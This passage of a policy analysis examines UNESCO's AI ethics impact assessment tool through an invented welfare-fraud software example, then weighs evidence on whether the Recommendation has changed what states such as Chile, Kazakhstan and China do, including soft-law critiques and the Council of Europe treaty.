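Each chapter ends with one table for positive impacts and one for negative impacts. For each harm, the team rates or describes:

- **gravity:** moderate or minor, serious, critical or catastrophic
- **scope:** whom the harm affects, directly or indirectly, and for how long
- **remediability:** how easily those affected could return to their earlier situation, from high to very low
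- **likelihood:** low, medium, high or very high, with no percentages attached

Severity combines gravity, scope and remediability. In the last column, the team records how far existing safeguards reduce the harm and what else it needs to do. It also sets its own conditions for "immediate stopping of the AI system" in extreme cases. UNESCO provides no formula for combining the ratings and sets no level at which a purchase must end, so even a harm rated catastrophic and very likely does not block the purchase unless national law or the authority's own rules require it.

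### An invented example: software to flag welfare fraud

Suppose a city wants software to flag likely fraud among its 100,000 benefit recipients, 2% of whom commit fraud. The software detects 90% of the fraudulent recipients and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claimants | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Honest claimants | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
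| All claimants | 6,700 | 93,300 | 100,000 |

Only about 27% of the flags are correct, because honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1. The supplier could truthfully advertise 94.9% accuracy, but a program that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate.

To judge proportionality, the city has to compare the software with its alternatives. If officials checked 6,700 claimants at random, they would expect to find 134 cases of fraud, so the software is useful for choosing which files to read. But it is a poor basis for stopping payments, because nearly three in four of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. Matching benefit records against payroll records might catch much of the same fraud with rules that officials can explain. The city should try this on past cases before it buys anything.

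The fairness chapter covers differences between groups in accuracy "or any other performance metric used", and the choice of metric matters a great deal. Suppose that 20,000 of the claimants speak a minority language, and that fraud and detection rates are the same for everyone. The software wrongly flags 10% of honest minority speakers, against 3.75% of other honest claimants, while the citywide totals stay as they are in the table. An honest minority speaker is then 2.7 times as likely to be flagged, and only about 16% of the flags in that group are right, against 33% in the rest of the population. The difference could look tolerable if the city compared only accuracy, which is 90% for the minority and 96% for everyone else. The city should ask bidders for the rate of false flags in each group.

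Human oversight depends on staffing. At an hour per file, reviewing 6,700 flags would occupy about four full-time officials for a year. With only one official, each file would get 15 minutes, and the reviewer might start approving flags by default. The city can check for this by counting rejections. About 73% of the flags are wrong, so a reviewer who rejects only 10% is missing most of the errors. Paragraph 62 of the Recommendation also lists welfare among the sensitive uses of AI systems whose effects oversight authorities should monitor.

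Under paragraph 38, people should know when a decision relies on AI, be able to get the reasons if it affects their rights, and be able to put their case to a staff member who can correct the decision. If one in ten of the wrongly flagged claimants complained, the city would have 490 complaints to handle. The severity of the harm depends on what happens after a claimant is flagged. A check of the file may be a minor harm, but a suspended payment could lead to a family losing its home. UNESCO's guidance gives economic loss and worsening health as examples of low remediability.

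The city is practically certain to flag thousands of honest claimants, and it should record that likelihood. A team could easily misjudge the likelihood as low by considering only the 5% chance that any one honest claimant is flagged.

The city could limit the software's use so that flags lead only to human review, never directly to a suspension. It could also ask for a stricter threshold. If the software then detected 60% of fraud and wrongly flagged 1% of honest claimants, it would produce 1,200 correct flags and 980 false ones, so 55% of flags would be correct. It would also miss 800 cases of fraud instead of 200. Alternatively, the city could use the payroll check alone, or hire more investigators instead of buying a system. UNESCO's form does not determine which option is best. On these figures, automatic suspension would be very hard to defend, but software that only selects files for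 review could be reasonable if the gap between groups closes and the city pays for enough reviewers.

### Documented uses

Few uses of UNESCO's tool are documented, and most are pilots in Latin America. *Uso responsable de inteligencia artificial en Chile* (Hermosilla, 2023), a presentation to Chile's Chamber of Deputies, lists an early trial on another welfare system. Chile's social security institute was developing models to reduce the number of uncollected benefits. GobLab, a public innovation laboratory at Adolfo Ibáñez University, tested UNESCO's tool there alongside an algorithmic impact assessment and measurements of statistical fairness. The presentation gives no results for UNESCO's tool.

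Apolitical's *Piloting UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment for public sector AI*, a case study written with AI assistance, describes later pilots by UNESCO and GobLab. Bogotá's city government assessed Chatico, its chatbot for citizens, and found unresolved questions about data management and governance. Five public bodies in Peru tried the tool on systems in fields including agriculture and energy regulation. In Paraguay, the private firm Excelsis used it on a chatbot for company data. Teams said the assessment started conversations about responsible AI that their organisations had not been having. The pilots show that organisations can use the tool, but they do not show that it makes systems safer, because there is no published account of what the teams changed afterwards.

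The tool may also help the authorities that supervise AI. According to ITU, a UNESCO project with the European Union and the Dutch digital infrastructure authority was to examine how, and was planned for 2024 and 2025. Better evidence could come from Latin America and the Caribbean, where the *Regional IA Roadmap* (2024) provides for annual reports on the use of both UNESCO tools. Those reports would be most useful if they recorded how many assessments led a public body to change or abandon a system.

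### Weaknesses and replies

The body that wants the system also judges it, as with the self-assessments under paragraph 57. UNESCO acknowledges that severity ratings depend partly on "the arbitrary judgement of project teams". It tries to limit the problem through consultation, publication and questions about auditors' conflicts of interest. Paragraph 58 of the Recommendation also suggests an independent AI ethics officer to oversee assessments. These checks are useful, but the project team controls most of them unless the law gives an outsider the power to demand changes. The external review in paragraph 53 is therefore very important.

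Suppliers may withhold information that the buyer needs. UNESCO recommends putting the questions into the tender and the resulting requirements into the contract. That should work best before the city signs, while bidders still want its business. It works less well when the product relies on another company's general-purpose model, because the bidder may not have the answers either.

Public records suggest the problem is widespread. *AI in Public Sector Transparency Tool* (Nayyar, Sengupta and Venturini, 2026) reviewed 27 registers and similar initiatives for a civil society and academic network that UNESCO facilitates. It found patchy information on suppliers and contracts, and hardly any on bias or complaints procedures. Its template for documenting public AI systems includes the government's right to audit the supplier, and a buyer could copy that right into its contracts.

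The form is also long, with more than 100 questions and sub-questions and 14 impact tables. UNESCO says the level of detail should match the project's scale, urgency and expected impact. According to Apolitical, teams typically finish in one or two sessions of about half a day each. Even two sessions would leave less than five minutes per question, which is enough to find gaps but not to test a system for bias. Ministerio de Hacienda's *Ministerios de Ciencia y Hacienda lanzan herramientas para un desarrollo responsable* reports the launch in Chile of a separate GobLab tool that measures bias and statistical fairness. Participants in UNESCO's pilots asked for a modular online version of the form in plainer language, but also for more environmental and social indicators. UNESCO says it is using their recommendations to revise the form.

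The remaining dispute is whether an ethical assessment might displace a human rights one. In *UNESCO’s Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), Global Partners Digital thought that the planned tool could become a standard assessment that takes proper account of human rights, but warned that it might "distract from" assessments based purely on human rights.

The distinction matters because human rights law limits when a government may sacrifice people's rights for other benefits. In the welfare example, a team could list the money recovered as a positive impact and the distress of honest claimants as a negative one, then decide that the money outweighs the distress. In a human rights assessment, the team would start with the claimants' rights to social security, privacy, equal treatment and a remedy, and check whether the law permits each interference with them.

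UNESCO adapted the tool's ratings from methods for human rights impact assessment, especially the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. It simplified these methods because it found existing models "often highly granular and oversized", and extended them to cover the environment and other living things. Paragraph 52 of the Recommendation also makes states' human rights obligations part of the assessment. However, the tool's questions reflect little of this. One is whether the system could affect fundamental human rights, but no follow-up question requires the team to name the legal basis for interfering with them.

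Nayyar and colleagues reverse the order in their template, placing ethics and privacy assessments under human rights. They also suggest using the template alongside either UNESCO's tool or a national human rights assessment. The accounts of the pilots describe no case in which UNESCO's tool replaced a human rights assessment, so the warning remains a prediction. A government can guard against such a replacement by requiring a legal analysis of the affected rights during the proportionality screening, and by forbidding the purchase if that analysis finds a violation.

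## Judging whether the Recommendation changes what states do

A government can order a legal analysis before every AI purchase without having taken the idea from UNESCO, so the rule alone does not show that the Recommendation had an effect. Judging its influence requires distinguishing between implementation, compliance and effectiveness. Implementation means the measures a state takes to carry out the Recommendation, such as a law, a budget or an oversight body. Compliance is a match between what a state does and what the text says, whatever the cause. Effectiveness is a change in what a state does that would not have happened without the text.

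Implementation, compliance and effect often occur separately. Nearly every country complies with paragraph 68, which rejects legal personality for AI systems, although few have taken steps to implement it. A ministry that creates an AI ethics committee without any staff has taken a step to implement the Recommendation but may comply with very little of it. A state that passes a data protection law it had planned for years can do well on both implementation and compliance, even if the Recommendation had no effect on what it did.

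A fair test of effectiveness has four steps:

1. Identify what changed. A statute, a budget line or a cancelled purchase counts for more than a strategy or a speech, because it costs the government something and outsiders can verify it.
2. Check whether the change came after 23 November 2021. The date of the first draft matters more than the date on which a law took effect.
3. Look for citations and copied wording in official documents. Copying is the better evidence, since a government can add a citation to a finished text at no cost.
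4. Ask whether another cause explains the change better. The main candidates are the EU AI Act, domestic politics and the AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted in 2019.

The fourth step is the hardest because the Recommendation overlaps with other texts. A national law that requires transparency and accountability could come from the OECD's principles as easily as from UNESCO's. A gender action plan within a digital policy (paragraph 88) or a programme to protect local languages from the effects of AI would be clearer evidence of the Recommendation's influence.

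### The official record

The states' own reports should be the first place to look. UNESCO's *Toward a draft text of a recommendation*, a planning paper written before the adoption, said states would be invited to report on their measures, generally every four years, and that the reports would be used to identify good practices and gaps. On that schedule, the first round fell around 2025. Public searches turn up no consolidated report on the replies, although one may exist among the papers of the Executive Board or of the General Conference that met in Samarkand in November 2025. Without it, outsiders cannot tell how many governments replied or what they reported.

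UNESCO's accounts of its own work are easier to find. In its *Strategic Results Report, 2024* (2024), which covers technology, UNESCO told its Executive Board that it had helped 60 member states that year, but this figure only counts recipients. To show that this help had an effect, UNESCO would need to name the laws, identify the passages that changed after its advice, and say what the governments had already planned. UNESCO also told a UN commission in 2025 that the first project funded by the McGovern Foundation had translated the Recommendation into "institutional and regulatory frameworks" in four countries, but it named no law or institution.

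Funding for the assessments came in stages, so an independent evaluation could compare what the early countries did with what the later ones did while they were still waiting. The McGovern Foundation paid for assessments in four countries, then five, then six. Japan's grants covered six, then twelve, then six more. The groups are small and the countries were not assigned at random, so the result would be suggestive at best, but it would still be better evidence than a count of countries helped.

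### Chile, Kazakhstan and China

Chile has the best-documented link between a UNESCO tool and a national policy. UNESCO worked with the government and a consultancy for a year on the readiness assessment, consulted more than 300 people, and wrote its recommendations explicitly for the coming update of the national AI policy. The government published that update in May 2024 and sent an AI bill to Congress the same month. The timing and the stated purpose are both consistent with the assessment having influenced the policy.

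The content of Chile's AI policy and laws is harder to attribute to the Recommendation. Chile published its first AI policy in October 2021, a month before the Recommendation. It passed laws on data protection and cybersecurity in 2024, after UNESCO advised it to strengthen both, but the data protection bill had been before Congress since 2017 and the cybersecurity bill since early 2022. Chile's AI bill sorts systems into levels of risk, as the EU AI Act does but the Recommendation does not.

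Some of UNESCO's other advice was less common, so its adoption would be better evidence of influence. UNESCO proposed AI strategies for individual municipalities and a working group on the effects of AI on culture. The assessment also found that Chile had no policies on AI and the environment. If the updated policy took up these points in similar terms, the EU AI Act would be an unlikely explanation. For now, we can reasonably conclude that the assessment fed into the policy process, but not that Chile's laws would be different without it.

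Kazakhstan's AI law took effect in January 2026 and UNESCO's readiness assessment began there in May, so the assessment cannot have caused the law. The Recommendation is older and could have influenced the drafters, but the law combines levels of risk with a list of prohibited practices, a structure much closer to that of the EU AI Act. The law would count as compliance with several paragraphs of the Recommendation, and Kazakhstan could properly list it in a report to UNESCO, but it is weak evidence that the Recommendation changed what the country did. The assessment could still influence later decisions, such as the detailed rules under the law or the budget for enforcing it. Anyone who wants to measure that influence should record now what the government already plans.

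China presents the opposite problem, since it has regulated AI heavily but mass surveillance, the practice critics most objected to, has continued. Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* (2022) listed China among the adopting states. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) noted within days of the adoption that UNESCO's members included countries known to use AI for mass surveillance, although paragraph 26 of the Recommendation rejects this use.

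Several Chinese rules match parts of the Recommendation. China's personal information law gives people rights over automated decisions, and the country's rules on recommendation algorithms let users switch off personalisation. Both fail the second step, because the law took effect on 1 November 2021, three weeks before UNESCO adopted the Recommendation, and the regulator had published a draft of the algorithm rules that August. China's requirement to label AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, passes the second step. It resembles paragraph 127, under which people should be able to tell when they are dealing with a machine. But China had regulated synthetic media since 2019, and its concern with controlling information explains the labelling requirement at least as well as the Recommendation does.

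China's personal information law allows cameras and identification equipment in public places where public security requires them, and the government has not given up that power. Since paragraph 26 does not define mass surveillance, China could report that it complies. The case shows that a state can join a consensus against a practice and continue it without visible consequences within UNESCO. It does not rule out that the Recommendation affects governments less committed to the practice.

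### What the cross-country indices can show

Three cases cannot settle a question about 193 states. Two indices cover far more countries, but neither was designed to measure effectiveness.

The 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI covers 135 countries. Its main finding is that government strategies and principles are spreading faster than bodies with the power to enforce them. For the first edition, in 2024, researchers in each of 138 countries collected public evidence on government frameworks, government actions and the work of groups outside government. This method is better at finding documents than practices that leave no public record, so countries that publish little may score lower than they deserve. The sample also changed between editions, so a difference in scores may not reflect a trend.

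The 2026 index from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group in Washington, covers 90 countries and scores them partly on whether they are implementing the Recommendation. No other large comparison addresses the Recommendation so directly. But CAIDP campaigns for the kind of rules it scores, and in earlier editions its reviewers answered each question with yes, partly or no. That scale barely distinguishes a country with a working regulator from one that only plans to have one. The evidence behind a "yes" is therefore worth checking before relying on it. If a country earned the point by starting a readiness assessment, the score would reflect only its contact with UNESCO.

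Neither index can separate the Recommendation's effect from other influences. All the member states adopted it on the same day, which leaves almost no comparable group of countries without it. Researchers could compare countries that used UNESCO's tools with countries that did not, but governments choose whether to take part. Suppose 80 countries begin an assessment and 40 of them pass an AI law within three years, twice the rate elsewhere. If 36 of the 40 were already preparing a bill when they began, the assessment could have prompted at most four laws. It might still have improved the other 36, but researchers could only find that out by comparing drafts.

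### The case for soft law, and the replies

Supporters of soft law argue that it works slowly and mostly through people inside a country. *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance*, which also covers industry codes and technical standards, describes soft law as a way to set expectations and guide behaviour.

The simplest way the Recommendation can change what states do is by giving them a shared vocabulary. Officials from Chile and Kazakhstan who both use its terms can compare oversight bodies or impact assessments without first agreeing on what the words mean. But a shared term can hide a disagreement, as "social scoring" does in paragraph 26.

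Technical help is more tangible. A ministry with three lawyers and no AI specialist may want to regulate AI but not know how, and UNESCO can supply questions, experts and examples. But this help depends on donors, and a government could get similar advice from the OECD, the EU or a law firm. Reporting requirements should also matter, because officials may act in order to have progress to report. That works only if somebody reads and compares the reports, which is difficult when states' replies are hard to find.

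Domestic groups, such as opposition politicians and charities, can also use the text to ask why a ministry that accepted paragraph 57 has published no assessment of its welfare software. This needs no sanctions and no resources from UNESCO, but it depends on a press, a parliament or courts that can embarrass the government, so it will probably be least effective in countries with the heaviest surveillance.

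The last argument is that soft law can become binding law, as when European data protection law grew out of decades of non-binding frameworks. There is little evidence so far that the Recommendation has had this effect. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI treaty were both completed after the Recommendation, but work on them began before it was adopted. The European Commission proposed the Act seven months before UNESCO adopted the Recommendation, and in 2019 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, began the work that led to its treaty.

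### The case against, and the replies

Critics begin by noting that joining the adoption by acclamation took governments no effort. This is less true of the steps that follow, since a government that invites a readiness assessment as long as India's has to put some work into it.

Self-selection is a stronger objection. States that volunteer for assessments probably already wanted to act, so their later laws may reflect only that willingness. Supporters can answer that a voluntary instrument is best placed to help willing governments. A better law in a willing state is a real effect, though it does not change what unwilling states do.

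There is also a risk that a voluntary text takes the place of binding rules. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* (2026), the philosopher Luciano Floridi extends this concern to the number of such texts. He argues that when international bodies issue more principles without more enforcement, each set loses its power to change behaviour, just as each unit of currency loses value when a central bank issues more money without more goods to buy. The early texts may do some good by settling an agenda, but by the tenth or twentieth, officials and companies have learned that nothing happens to those who ignore them.

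Floridi describes three ways this happens. Audiences tire of summits that all call themselves historic. Distrust of one empty declaration spreads to other institutions. And companies and states face the same incentives as before, so they attend the meetings and change little. He argues that the result can be worse than having no text, because the public assumes someone is in charge and campaigners spend their limited time drafting principles.

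Floridi distinguishes "iterative" soft law, which moves towards binding rules, from "substitutive" soft law, which replaces them. An iterative text should have a review or expiry clause, a timetable for a binding successor, duties for identifiable actors, and some monitoring or reporting. He finds that the Recommendation has none of these.

He is mistaken about monitoring, because the duty to report under UNESCO's constitution meets his standard of a reporting obligation "however minimal". He is right that the Recommendation has no timetable for a binding successor. But neither do the OECD's principles, which he counts as arguably iterative because the OECD reviews its members' policies and EU legislators drew on the principles. His example suggests that the institutions around a text matter more than its clauses.

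Some of his evidence also predates the Recommendation. He cites Australia's Robodebt scheme, which unlawfully claimed debts from welfare recipients, and the Dutch welfare fraud system SyRI as harms in countries that had adopted AI ethics principles. Both systems were in place before the OECD adopted its principles in 2019, and a Dutch court stopped SyRI in 2020, before UNESCO's text existed, so they are not evidence that the Recommendation gave people false comfort. They do support his preference for hard law, since the Dutch court relied on the European Convention on Human Rights.

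Floridi concedes that even texts that substitute for binding rules can spread norms, build skills and give campaigners a vocabulary. He says that evidence that successive declarations made binding agreements more likely would prove him wrong. He gives no example of a government that dropped a bill because of the Recommendation, so in UNESCO's case the substitution he fears is a plausible but undocumented risk.

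### A binding treaty as the alternative

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is the Recommendation's closest legally binding counterpart. It opened for signature in September 2024 to states inside and outside Europe. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026.

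The treaty needs five ratifications, including three from member states of the Council of Europe, followed by a waiting period of at least three months. The EU's ratification does not count toward those three because the EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from the 15 signatories that are member states. If all four arrived in December 2026, the treaty would enter into force in April 2027 at the earliest. Until then, its provisions are not binding, and it has fewer participants than the Recommendation.

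Ratification would not show whether the treaty is effective either. The treaty lets each party choose how to deal with the private sector. The EU declared that it would apply the treaty's obligations to private companies through the AI Act, which it had already passed. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies directly, while Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures", the same kind of phrase that critics disliked in the Recommendation. Floridi himself cites a contested 2002 study in which the legal scholar Oona Hathaway found that ratifying human rights treaties could, under some conditions, be associated with worse conduct. A binding text gives courts and other governments more grounds for action, but its effects need to be judged by the same four-step test.

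### Riyadh and the American withdrawal

UNESCO most recently tried to renew support for the Recommendation at its fourth Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, which Saudi Arabia hosted in Riyadh in September 2026. Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026) reports that Asa Regner, UNESCO's deputy director-general, said at the opening that governance "struggles to keep pace" with AI. The forum was meant to explore how to turn principles into practice.

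Ministers and other representatives adopted a joint declaration on 15 September, after a closed session. allAfrica's *Une déclaration internationale appelle à un déploiement 'éthique, sûr et durable'* (2026) reports that the declaration stressed the importance of continuing to build on the Recommendation and called for more UNESCO support for national strategies and particular attention to developing countries, especially in Africa. The article mentions no deadline, budget or new reporting duty. By Floridi's argument, the declaration is one more text that reduces the credibility of the others. A kinder reading is that it directs governments back to an existing text instead of adding new principles, and the call for more support could matter if donors pay for it.

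Saudi Arabia's record shows how easily alignment with the Recommendation can be mistaken for evidence of its effect. Xinhua's *بدء أعمال منتدى اليونسكو العالمي لأخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي في الرياض* (2026) reports that Abdullah Alghamdi, head of the Saudi data and AI authority, told the UNESCO forum in Riyadh that his country had adopted a data protection law in 2021 and AI ethics principles in 2022 that were in line with the Recommendation. The data protection law dates from September 2021, two months before UNESCO adopted the Recommendation. The ethics principles came afterwards and may well owe something to UNESCO, but their alignment shows compliance rather than influence, and they are themselves soft law.

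The United States, by contrast, is leaving UNESCO. It rejoined in July 2023, but its government announced in July 2025 that it would withdraw again, effective 31 December 2026. It therefore remains a member, with a duty to report, for a few more weeks. Its federal AI policy changed sharply in January 2025, when a new president revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI. The country belonged to UNESCO both before and after that change, so domestic politics is a far better explanation for it than UNESCO membership.

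The American departure will probably matter more for UNESCO's budget than for American policy. UNESCO put the American share of its budget at about 8% in 2025. Digital Watch's *UNESCO Executive Board* (2025) records that states raised financial pressure and the effect of withdrawals at a board meeting that October. Less money could mean fewer assessments and less follow-up in the countries that asked for help. American AI companies will still encounter the Recommendation abroad wherever a member state writes one of its clauses into a law or contract.
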